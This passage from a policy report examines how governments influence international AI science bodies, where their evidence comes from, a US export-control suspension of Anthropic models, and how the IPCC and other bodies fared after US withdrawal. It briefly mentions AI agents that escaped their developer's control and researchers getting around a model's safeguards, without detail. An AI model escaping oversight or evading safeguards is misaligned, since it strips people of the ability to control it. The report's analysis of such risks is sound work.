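These cases involve governments with strong reasons to resist, so they are weak evidence about Kenya or Indonesia, where officials might well use a report more if they had commented on it. Participation probably helps most with governments that are short of expertise or time. Those governments are also the least likely to threaten the Panel, so it is harder to justify excluding them to protect it from political pressure.

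### The Oxford proposal for a council of states

An early UN draft from March 2025 would have split the Panel into an advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested turning the advisory committee into a council of 40 member states. The council would have approved the experts, and it would also have approved the annual report, ideally by consensus but by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

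Each amendment to the experts' text would have required the approval of two thirds of the council. Any state on the council could have added a footnote of dissent, which Morse and colleagues compared to the reservations that states attach to treaties. They argued that AI changes too fast for the IPCC's consensus rule, and that political support would increase a report's publicity and influence.

Two thirds of a 40-member council is 27 states. One hostile government could not have changed the text alone, whereas at the IPCC a single government can hold up a sentence. But 27 governments could have rewritten the scientists' conclusions, and 14 could have withheld approval from the whole report. If developing countries had held the same share of seats as they do of UN membership, they would have had about 28, just enough to amend any sentence. They might have had fewer, because the proposal would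 have favoured leading AI countries in the elections.

The proposal protects the findings well from changes by a single government but poorly from changes by a large coalition. The final resolution replaced both committees with a single body of experts, which protects the text better from coalitions but gives governments no formal way to be heard.

The Panel could let governments comment on its findings without giving them a vote by adopting the Safety Report's procedure. Panel members could send governments a near-final draft, publish the comments and print any dissent beside the relevant passage. This would give poorer countries a chance to point out errors about their own circumstances. But a government that sees a draft early can pressure a member who lives or works in its territory, so the comment period should be short and members should not have to defend individual sentences to their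 own governments.

### What the reports say about catastrophic risks

If governments had influenced the texts, the wording might have changed when their policies did. Loss of control and catastrophic misuse are two useful subjects to compare. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In catastrophic misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.

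The 2025 edition of the Safety Report was finished before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Britain published it nine days after his inauguration. The British institute changed its name on 14 February, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. That edition and a November 2024 OECD paper, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, were therefore written before both policy changes, and the other two reports in the table came after them.

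| Report | On loss of control | On catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OECD paper, November 2024 | Lists harm from AI systems whose objectives do not match people's values among ten priority risks | Lists sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems, among the same ten |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities; experts disagree widely about the next several years | Models can give some guidance on known weapons, but a real attempt still needs considerable expertise and resources |
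| Safety Report, February 2026 | Current systems still lack the capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons |
| Panel, July 2026 | The risk grows significantly as systems gain more agency, and reliable methods of control are lacking | AI is lowering the expertise needed for engineered pathogens, but the extent of the danger is poorly understood |

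The warnings about loss of control became stronger after the American and British governments had moved away from the word "safety", which is evidence against either government having softened them. But AI agents also improved a great deal over these 18 months, so the warnings would probably have become stronger under any government. The test is even less informative about misuse, because both governments kept weapons and cyberattacks among their priorities, and stronger wording on those subjects would have suited them.

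The subjects that the two governments wanted to drop are a better test. In February 2025 the British institute dropped its focus on bias. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's framework for managing AI risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses disinformation at length, warns that biased AI can lead to illegal discrimination, and lists greenhouse gas emissions among AI's growing environmental effects. On this evidence, its members did not avoid these subjects to suit either government.

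The Safety Report is a less clear case. Its 2025 edition listed bias as its own risk under AI malfunctions, alongside unreliability and loss of control (Global Relay, *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*). It also had a chapter on the environment. The 2026 edition has no separate chapter on bias or the environment, although it still has one on influence and manipulation.

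The change fits British and American policy, but ordinary editorial reasons explain it at least as well. The writers organized the 2026 edition around current capabilities, "emerging risks" and ways to manage them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They also dropped the separate chapters on privacy, copyright and market concentration, which neither government had singled out. By then the UN had created a panel with a much broader remit, so a narrower Safety Report made sense. Readers would not have to guess at the reason for the new scope if Bengio's team explained who had proposed it and why.

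The OECD's papers are harder to compare because they cover different questions. The 2024 paper covered risks and also recommended policies, including limits on some uses of AI. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030*, published in early 2026, describes four scenarios, from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at most mental work. It is mainly about capabilities, so its lack of a new list of dangers does not show that a government asked for one to be left out.

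Governments influenced the Panel's text most clearly through its mandate. Its members wrote that the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside their remit to the extent that it concerns the military domain. They identified misuse by non-state groups as a gap in the evidence. But the mandate kept the Panel from addressing whether AI could help a government's weapons programme, without any official having to edit a draft.

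Researchers who compare published texts also cannot detect self-censorship or sentences that the authors removed before publication. The Safety Report and the Panel are not independent tests, because Bengio helps lead both. The IPCC makes this research easier by publishing earlier drafts with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If researchers had the same material from the other bodies, they could check which government asked for a change and whether the authors made it.

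### Did the Panel smooth over disagreement?

The criticism of the Panel's text has come from academics. Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet its first report presents a "smoothed broad consensus". They say that 40 experts from many disciplines should be expected to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable partly because it shows where they do. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority views and state how confident it is in each finding.

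The complaint is stronger for some parts of the report than for others. On economics, the members describe wide disagreement. They cite forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation, and they contrast job losses among young American workers with Danish studies that found almost no effect. They also list seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

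The members show much less of the debate about loss of control. They write that the risk grows significantly as agents become more autonomous, but they do not explain how many experts doubt this or why. The 2025 Safety Report noted in one sentence that some experts found loss of control implausible while others thought it likely. A government that wants to dismiss the Panel's warning could point to sceptical scientists and claim that the members had ignored them. Printing the sceptics' case beside the warning would weaken that claim.

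Ressa had offered a partial defence a week before the criticism appeared. She argued that a text 40 people can accept will leave out the most alarming claims, so readers should treat it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her argument answers anyone who suspects exaggeration, but not Tucker and colleagues, who object that readers cannot see what the members left out. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai instead said the report's true value lay in the high degree of consensus that experts from different countries had reached so quickly. A government that wants common ground with its rivals may find agreement more useful than a careful record of dissent.

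Tucker and colleagues' other complaint is that frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more attention than the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. The report's section headings only partly support this. Of the eight main findings, two are mainly about advanced capabilities and agents, four are about the concentration of AI, unequal access and the conditions that make AI useful, and two are about information and human rights. The publicity puts more emphasis on catastrophe. In the UN's press release, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

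It is reasonable for the critics to ask the members to explain how they ranked their subjects, whatever the members' motive. In July the Panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance tools among the subjects it planned for its briefs. The first brief, in September, was instead about agents that escaped their developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in was a good reason to change the order, but the members had not published a method for choosing subjects, so their critics had to judge for themselves whether the change was due more to urgency or to personal interest.

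## Where the evidence comes from

The Panel's members control their text, but they run no tests. The Safety Report also relies on existing research, so both depend on what companies, institutes and universities measure and choose to publish. Even scientists whom no government can dismiss or edit may therefore have little evidence to write about.

### Who produced the main findings

A central claim in the July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that the length of the software tasks leading AI systems can complete is doubling every four to seven months. The figure comes from METR, an American non-profit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and works out the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The Panel adapted its graph of the trend from Epoch AI, another American non-profit.

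The Panel's evidence on cybersecurity comes mostly from Anthropic, the American company that built the AI model Mythos. The members cite Anthropic's report that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which processes video. They also cite Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. (The members call this a 1,000% surge, but on these figures it is at least 1,300%.) Mozilla's engineers had to check and repair the bugs themselves, so their account gives Anthropic's claims some outside support. But they relied on Anthropic for access to a model that it withheld from the public.

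The weakest-sourced statement is that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its only reference is a blog post by Google's chief executive, who can't speak for other developers.

The Safety Report's 2026 edition relies on developers for two of its most alarming findings. Companies' own tests of new models are the basis for its warning that AI could help novices develop biological weapons, and their security analyses supplied the evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Outsiders would struggle to repeat either kind of work because the tests involve dangerous details and the analyses use customers' records.

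National institutes also contribute to these headline findings, though less. The Panel reports that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, a figure from a study in *Science* by researchers at the British AI Security Institute and several universities.

| Finding | Report | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months | Panel | Non-profit evaluator (METR) |
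| A model found software flaws that people had missed for decades | Panel | Developer (Anthropic), with some support from Mozilla |
| Extra training makes a model up to 51% more persuasive | Panel | National institute and universities |
| Tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons | Safety Report | Developers |
| Groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks | Safety Report | Developers |

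Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel criticizes developers for assessing their own systems and then uses "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" without explaining how it corrects for this. The criticism is fair for the OpenBSD flaw and the Google figure. It is less fair for METR, which does not build models, although METR too can test only what developers let it use. The results on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, fall in between, because Epoch AI runs the test but OpenAI paid for its creation. The Panel reports that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel could answer most of the objection by stating, beside each main finding, who ran the test and who gave them access.

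The three bodies also use one another's work. Bengio writes in his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report that its scenarios draw on new OECD research. The Panel, citing the Safety Report, warns that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The same claim in two of these places may therefore rest on one piece of evidence.

### What the three bodies can demand

The Panel's mandate to review existing research gives its members no power to demand a model, a test result or a document. The Safety Report has no legal basis for such demands. The OECD is slightly better placed because its Convention commits member states to supply the information it needs for its work, but this duty does not extend to companies.

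Evidence about unreleased models therefore depends on the developer's consent or on the disclosures that national law requires. Some methods need more than ordinary access because they use a model's internal activity. For example, researchers can train a program on this activity to predict whether the model is being honest, but they can check a closed model this way only if its developer lets them see inside it.

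The Safety Report's secretariat includes staff of the AI Security Institute, whose colleagues test unreleased models. This might help the writers know which questions to ask, but they review existing research, so they cannot cite results the institute keeps confidential. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition. A company could point out an error about its own model without supplying the correct figure.

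Incident data are easier to get but patchy. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so it misses incidents the press doesn't cover. EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but those authorities need not pass the details to an international panel. Some developers publish anonymized summaries of how people use their models. The Panel notes that these summaries follow no common standard, and that developers may not know how people use models they download and run themselves.

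Researchers can sometimes get records from sources other than AI companies. The Panel cites a Stanford study of young American workers' jobs that used data from ADP, a large payroll company, and its evidence from Denmark comes from government registers. A country with good records can open them to researchers without asking an AI company for anything.

### What companies tell the OECD

Of the three bodies, the OECD comes closest to collecting information directly from developers, through its reporting framework. The framework began with reports from 19 organizations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from about 44 organizations.

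The OECD does not review or verify these voluntary reports before publishing them. Companies must also leave out confidential information, which excludes much of what a safety researcher would most like to know. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), who assessed the first round for the Brookings Institution, found that preparing the reports had internal and external value for the companies. That gives companies a reason to take part, but a company can learn a lot from preparing a report that gives outsiders no evidence that its safeguards work.

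The total of 44 also overstates how many developers have reported, because it includes organizations that only use AI, such as a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a second version that was easier for small firms and asked developers and users different questions. More than 50 organizations promised to complete it. Amazon and Mistral AI were among them, but six months later neither had a 2026 report on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years, but Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list for either year.

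A government could ask its companies to stop reporting, and they would break no rule by agreeing. American organizations filed only seven of the 35 reports in 2026, but if they withdrew, the OECD would lose most of its reports from companies that build the most advanced models.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed that it could also withdraw the models themselves. It sent Anthropic a directive under its export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive told the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive cited national security but gave no specific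 details of the concern.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week but allowed only limited access to the more advanced Mythos 5, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

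The government let Mythos 5 return to selected organizations on 26 June. Four days later the Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

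The Panel published its first report on 1 July, the day Anthropic planned to start restoring access to two of the world's most advanced models. Read literally, the US government's June letter had barred most of the Panel's members from using either model, since few of them appear to be US citizens. It also covered foreign staff at the British institute, at Mila and at every university abroad. The government was not aiming at the Panel, but it needed no other country's vote to restrict the members' access, whereas in February it had been unable to keep any scientist off the Panel.

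The damage to research was probably small. The members were reviewing earlier work, and no known finding was lost. But a university team in the middle of an experiment might have had to start again, especially if the model came back with different safeguards and the old measurements no longer matched the new ones. Tucker and colleagues add that the government imposed and reversed the suspension at its own discretion, without a process set out in law. A researcher abroad therefore could not predict how long it would last.

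Another order could be worse for foreign scientists. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that did so could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. In June, Anthropic's American customers lost the models too, so they had reason to want the order lifted quickly. If only foreigners were cut off, the government would face less pressure at home to restore access.

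### If a national institute stopped publishing

The long reference list in the Panel's July report does not appear to include any of the American centre's work, so the report would have lost little if the centre had stopped publishing. The British institute would be harder to do without, because its researchers produced some of the evidence on persuasion and it publishes tests that few others have the staff or access to run.

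Non-profits could take over part of this work. METR already measures how capable AI agents are, and Apollo Research, a British organization, tests models for deception. Both need developers' permission to test an unreleased model, and METR is subject to American law. Universities can test models that are on the market, but the Panel notes that realistic tests of AI agents cost far more to build than a quiz, and that few organizations have paid for them. The institutes in countries such as Japan and Singapore could do more, but they would have to negotiate their own agreements with developers. A new tester would also probably use different tasks, so researchers could not easily compare its results with earlier ones to see whether models were becoming more dangerous.

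The European Commission has the strongest legal position of the possible replacements. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, evaluate them itself. These powers would help if the British government closed its institute while American companies kept selling their models in Europe. They would help much less after another order like the one in June, because they apply to models on the European market and the order would have removed the model from that market.

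### Does a review need a laboratory?

A defender of the Panel could reply that it does not need a laboratory, just as the IPCC reviews climate science without running weather stations. Published research on AI comes from many countries, and experienced scientists know how to give less weight to a company's claims about its own product and consider what the company gains by making them. A developer that says its model might help someone build a weapon has to pay for extra safeguards, so its warning may be more believable than a boast, although the warning also advertises a powerful product.

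This reply works well for AI's effects on people, which researchers can study wherever people use it. The Panel cites a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, in which students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test. It also cites research on machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". Neither kind of study depends on a government institute in London or Washington. The reply also works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which neither the developer nor its government can switch off once they have been downloaded.

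The reply fails for the newest closed models, partly because outsiders can test a model kept on its developer's computers only if the developer lets them. In climate science, by comparison, any country can measure the temperature of the air above it. Most developers of these closed models are in the United States and China. The Panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

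Reviewers who discount a company's claim become more cautious, but they do not learn whether it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten new models has a dangerous capability, and that a developer's tests miss it half the time but never raise a false alarm. If the developer reports that a model is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95). If an independent institute then runs different, equally good tests and also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3% (0.025 / 0.925). If the institute has closed, and reviewers who suspect the developer of optimism assume that its tests miss 80% of dangerous models, they will put the chance at about 8% (0.08 / 0.98). They have weighed the evidence by its origin, as the reply recommends, but they know less than they would with the institute's result.

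The scientists can tell governments that this evidence is missing, and the Panel's first report already has a section on gaps. Institutes could reduce the harm from a future closure by publishing their test methods and storing copies of their results in more than one country. Researchers elsewhere could then continue the same measurements if the developer still let them use the model.

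## What happened to other international bodies when a large member left

A government that cannot control an international body can still leave it and withdraw its money, experts and endorsement. The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel's members, has never funded the Panel and declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. Both bodies are too new to show how a lack of US support affects them over several years. The IPCC, which does the same kind of work on climate change, is a better guide because it has operated without its biggest funder for almost two years.

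### From a missed meeting to a formal exit

In February 2025, the Trump administration halted American scientists' participation in the IPCC and decided to skip its next meeting, in Hangzhou, China, according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment*. NASA stopped one of its own participants from attending and ended its funding for a technical support unit, an office that helps IPCC authors, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC*. The other governments met anyway and agreed that work on the next assessment could go ahead, but they could not agree on a deadline, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*.

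NASA also fired its chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, but she kept her post as co-chair of the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. That August, Jim Skea, the British scientist who chairs the IPCC, said he saw "no route to her leaving that role", according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC. The IPCC responded that any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part in its work, "with or without a formal announcement". Countries do not join the IPCC by signing a treaty, so the withdrawal had little legal effect. The United States had already stopped attending and paying a year earlier. It could still return for a single meeting to object to a text, much as it joined the talks on the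 UN's environment report only at the end.

### How much money the IPCC lost

The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year in voluntary contributions and spends most of it bringing people from poorer countries to its meetings. The United States gave an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden but has given nothing under Trump, according to the Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific* (2026).

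In a paper for member governments, the IPCC (2026) secretariat reported preliminary figures for 2025. It had spent 6.9 million Swiss francs (CHF) and received CHF 3.8 million. Its cash reserves fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million over the year. (A franc was worth about $1.17 in December 2026.)

This deficit predates the American exit, since the IPCC also spent more than it received in 2024, while Biden was still president. The average American payment is about CHF 1.45 million at the December 2026 exchange rate, just under half of the 2025 shortfall, so the IPCC would have run a deficit that year even if the United States had kept paying.

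Two accounts of the crisis apply the figure of 30% to different things. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that the value of the IPCC's trust fund fell by roughly 30% "in recent years" because of the lost American money and uneven support from others. The Lowy Institute describes the shortfall left by the United States as roughly 30% of the fund's value. That cannot be right as worded, since a year of American payments equals only about a tenth of the reserves, but the shortfall is close to 30% of yearly contributions.

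| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in reserves during 2025 | 3.1 / 17.8 | 17% |
| Average US payment against reserves at the start of 2026 | 1.45 / 14.7 | 10% |
| Average US payment against the yearly budget, in dollars | 1.7 / 9 | 19% |
| Average US payment against all contributions, if added to those of 2025 | 1.45 / (3.8 + 1.45) | 28% |

The 28% figure is the best measure of lost income, provided the other donors would have given the same amounts if the United States had kept paying. The trust fund's 30% fall happened over more than one year, so it does not conflict with the 17% fall in 2025.

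The secretariat also worked out how much it needs to finish the current assessment, the seventh since 1990. It expects to spend CHF 32.9 million between 2026 and 2029 if nothing changes, and wants to keep CHF 5 million in case it has to close down in an orderly way. If governments contribute *c* million francs a year, then

14.7 + 4*c* − 32.9 = 5,

which gives *c* = 5.8. At the 2025 level of 3.8, the reserves would drop below CHF 5 million in the second half of 2027 and run out by the end of 2028.

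Contributions have since fallen. In June 2026 the IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told a UN climate meeting that only 19% of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* put contributions at CHF 3.5 million by the autumn. In October governments failed to agree on any budget for the coming years, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that IPCC scientists published an open letter about the money and the timetable in November.

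On 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments approved an IPCC budget of about CHF 10 million for 2027, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. The IPCC is now allowed to spend that money, but it still has to raise the funds or take them from its reserves.

### What survived

No government has tried to abolish the IPCC, and its scientific work has continued. By June 2026 it had chosen all the authors for the current cycle, and every planned report was progressing.

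American scientists are still among the IPCC's authors. When the State Department cancelled the usual process for nominating authors, ten universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, opened a web portal for applications. They could do so because the IPCC also accepts nominations from organizations with observer status. Of the 664 authors announced in 2025, 46 were American, more than from any other country.

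The United States had supplied 210 authors two cycles earlier. Pamela McElwee, a Rutgers University professor who helped to organize the nominations, said the American total was as high as in the previous cycle. If so, most of the fall from 210 happened before Trump's second term. McElwee was not worried by the smaller number, because it had made room for researchers from other countries. For the first time, more than half of the authors come from developing and emerging economies.

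Philanthropists paid, at modest cost, for Americans writing a report on cities to attend meetings in person. The funding didn't protect scientists from employers who tell them what to write, and McElwee worried more about that interference than about the numbers.

### What suffered

To save money, the IPCC secretariat left a junior post empty, cut staff travel where it could and scheduled meetings back to back. It also drew up longer lists of possible savings. A milder list would reduce outreach travel by 50% to 70% and move many author meetings online. Under the harshest, every meeting would be online and nobody would edit, translate or print the new reports. The IPCC could then operate on CHF 3.8 million a year and still have CHF 12.5 million at the end of 2029, but it would be much less useful to officials who do not read English.

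Attendance at meetings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was already low. In October 2025, 89 of the 195 member countries sent representatives to Lima (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). In March 2026, 106 sent representatives to Bangkok. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) explains that some members with limited resources stayed away because the most important dispute was not on the provisional agenda.

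That dispute is over the timetable for the three main reports, and it has harmed the IPCC more than the lost money has. Governments have failed to settle it at six meetings in a row. The European Union, small island states and many others want all three reports before the end of the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's review of progress, which ends in November 2028. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia want at least one report to come later. They argue that poorer countries need more time to contribute and to review drafts, and that scientists should not work to a political deadline. Robert Vautard, a French climate scientist who co-chairs an IPCC working group, said that approving a timetable usually takes "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026).

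Governments have argued for almost three years over when the last report should be delivered, but the gap between the two sides is small. The four options left in October would deliver it between September 2028 and July 2029, a range of ten months (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

The dispute began in January 2024, a year before Trump's return, and the first two failed meetings took place under Biden, so the American exit did not cause it. The present administration might not have helped even if the United States had stayed, given its objections to the UN's environment report. One advantage of the exit is that there will be one fewer likely objector when governments approve the summaries line by line, unless the United States returns.

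The shortage of money and the dispute over report dates made each other worse. In October, India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget before the work plan. In December, the countries that wanted later reports tried to pass a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave up when China sided with the majority, a French diplomatic source told AFP (*Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*, Boursorama). France was on the winning side, so the source has an interest in this version.

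In the December deal, governments also postponed funding for some of the meetings where authors prepare the main reports, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań*, which summarizes a Climate Home News article. Governments will return to the timetable in Singapore in March 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

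### Why other governments did not fill a small gap

If the other 194 members had split the missing $1.7 million equally, each would have paid less than $9,000 a year. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who studies the IPCC, suggested that five or six countries could cover the loss for less than half a million dollars each. Skea agreed that it was "not big money". Yet the Lowy Institute found in April 2026 that no one had made up the shortfall, and contributions had not recovered by the autumn.

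One reason is that the IPCC's reports are free, so a government that pays nothing receives the same report as one that pays a million francs. More than 80% of the members have never contributed. Each government can also wait for another to contribute, especially when no rule sets anyone's share.

At the start of 2026, the IPCC's reserves would have covered about 20 months of planned spending, which made it easier for governments to delay contributions. That spring, IPCC chair Jim Skea told Inside Climate News that he did not have "existential angst" about the situation. He was probably right, but a finance ministry with other bills to pay could take that as a reason not to act. By October he was warning that the IPCC might not finish the assessment.

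The lack of a publication date must also have made it harder to persuade treasuries to pay more for the reports. Governments that were content to see the reports later had little reason to speed them up.

Governments were more willing to pay for something specific. An IPCC budget paper from October 2025 lists about CHF 900,000 in earmarked money for a support unit in Malaysia that serves Calvin's working group. The money came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, and from American payments for 2023 and 2024. While the general fund kept shrinking, the other four governments paid for the kind of office that NASA had stopped funding. It is unclear whether they meant to replace NASA's money.

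The UN climate convention, the treaty body that organizes the yearly climate summits, did better than the IPCC. In 2025 its members agreed to a core budget of €81.5 million for two years, 10% more than before. China's share rose from 15% to 20%, and Bloomberg Philanthropies promised to cover the American share of 22%, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι χώρες συμφώνησαν σε αύξηση 10% του προϋπολογισμού του ΟΗΕ*, citing Reuters. The American share is about €9 million a year, more than five times what the IPCC had lost from the United States. A likely explanation is that the convention bills each country a set amount, so a new donor knew exactly how much it was replacing, while the IPCC could only ask everyone to give more.

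### UNESCO and the World Health Organization

Two larger UN agencies show what happens when the missing money is too much for reserves to absorb.

UNESCO lost its American dues, 22% of its regular budget, after its members admitted Palestine in October 2011. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to a UN agency that does this, so the Obama administration had to stop paying although it wanted to remain a member. UNESCO approved a budget of $653 million for 2014 and 2015 but planned to spend only $507 million. An emergency fund, with Qatar and Saudi Arabia among its largest donors, covered part of the loss. The United States left at the end of 2018, returned in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. By then the long dispute had forced UNESCO to find other money, and the United States provided only about 8% of its total budget, according to Audrey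 Azoulay, its director-general at the time.

The WHO had less time to adjust, because Trump gave notice on his first day back in office and the exit took effect a year later, in January 2026. The United States had supplied roughly 15% of the WHO's income, mostly earmarked for specific programmes. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and its workforce by more than a fifth. Its members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, and China promised $500 million over five years.

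| Body | Income lost | What it cut | Who replaced the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, from 2025 | About 28% of yearly contributions | Travel and one junior post; reserves covered most of the loss | Nobody for the general fund; four governments paid for one support unit |
| UNESCO, from 2011 | 22% of the regular budget | About 22% of planned spending for 2014 and 2015 | Emergency donors at first, then a wider range of voluntary donors |
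| WHO, from 2025 | Roughly 15% of all income | 21% of the planned budget and more than a fifth of staff | Members through higher dues, and China |

The WHO cut its budget by more than the American share because other rich countries were reducing their aid at the same time. The American exit also encouraged Argentina to leave, which it announced within weeks. Britain and Singapore similarly left UNESCO in the 1980s, a year after the United States did.

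### What studies of withdrawal and survival have found

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas collected about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organizations since 1945. They used regression analysis to compare explanations based on domestic politics, the organization's design and relations between states. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members and when an important member had already left, while nationalist governments were not the main cause.

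The second of those results is bad news for any body that the United States leaves. But withdrawal used to be rare, with about 200 cases in some 70 years. Trump's order of January 2026 alone named 66 bodies, about a third as many. The comparison is loose, because the order included UN offices and informal partnerships that the study would not have counted, but it suggests that past patterns may not hold.

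Most international organizations survive a member's departure, but many eventually cease to exist. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced more than 500 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2015 and found that over a third no longer existed. Her later article, *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), used statistics and case histories to show that outside shocks such as wars and economic crises were a leading cause. Organizations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure were more likely to fail.

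An organization can also survive but achieve very little. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) sorted economic organizations by whether they still made progress towards their goals. About half did, roughly a tenth were dead, and the other 38% were "zombies", which still held meetings and employed staff but did little of what their founders had intended. Organizations that could attract good staff and had some freedom to act were more likely to stay alive. On this view, counting only closures greatly overstates how well organizations are doing.

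Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra studied which features help international organizations last. *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021) covers 150 organizations founded since 1816 and uses survival analysis to estimate how each feature changes the risk of an organization ending in any given year. Organizations with large secretariats lasted longer. Their staff can find new tasks, look for allies among the members and adapt when conditions change. The cause may partly run the other way, because governments are more likely to pay for a large staff at an organization they already mean to keep.

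Of the three AI efforts, only the OECD is the kind of organization these studies cover. It is old and has a large staff, so it should last, but its members could still close a small programme inside it. The Panel belongs to the UN, and the Safety Report is a project without formal members, so the statistics apply to them only by analogy. On that basis, their youth and small staffs count against them, while support from most of the world's governments counts in the Panel's favour. Gray's result may be the most relevant for the Panel, which could keep its 40 members and meet its yearly deadline but still produce reports too cautious or too thin for anyone to use.

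### AI and the January 2026 withdrawal list

None of the 66 bodies on Trump's list was devoted to AI. The Panel was not listed, although the General Assembly had created it more than four months earlier. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, which lends staff to the Panel, were not listed either. The listed bodies closest to AI were the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that issues statements on human rights and digital technology, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

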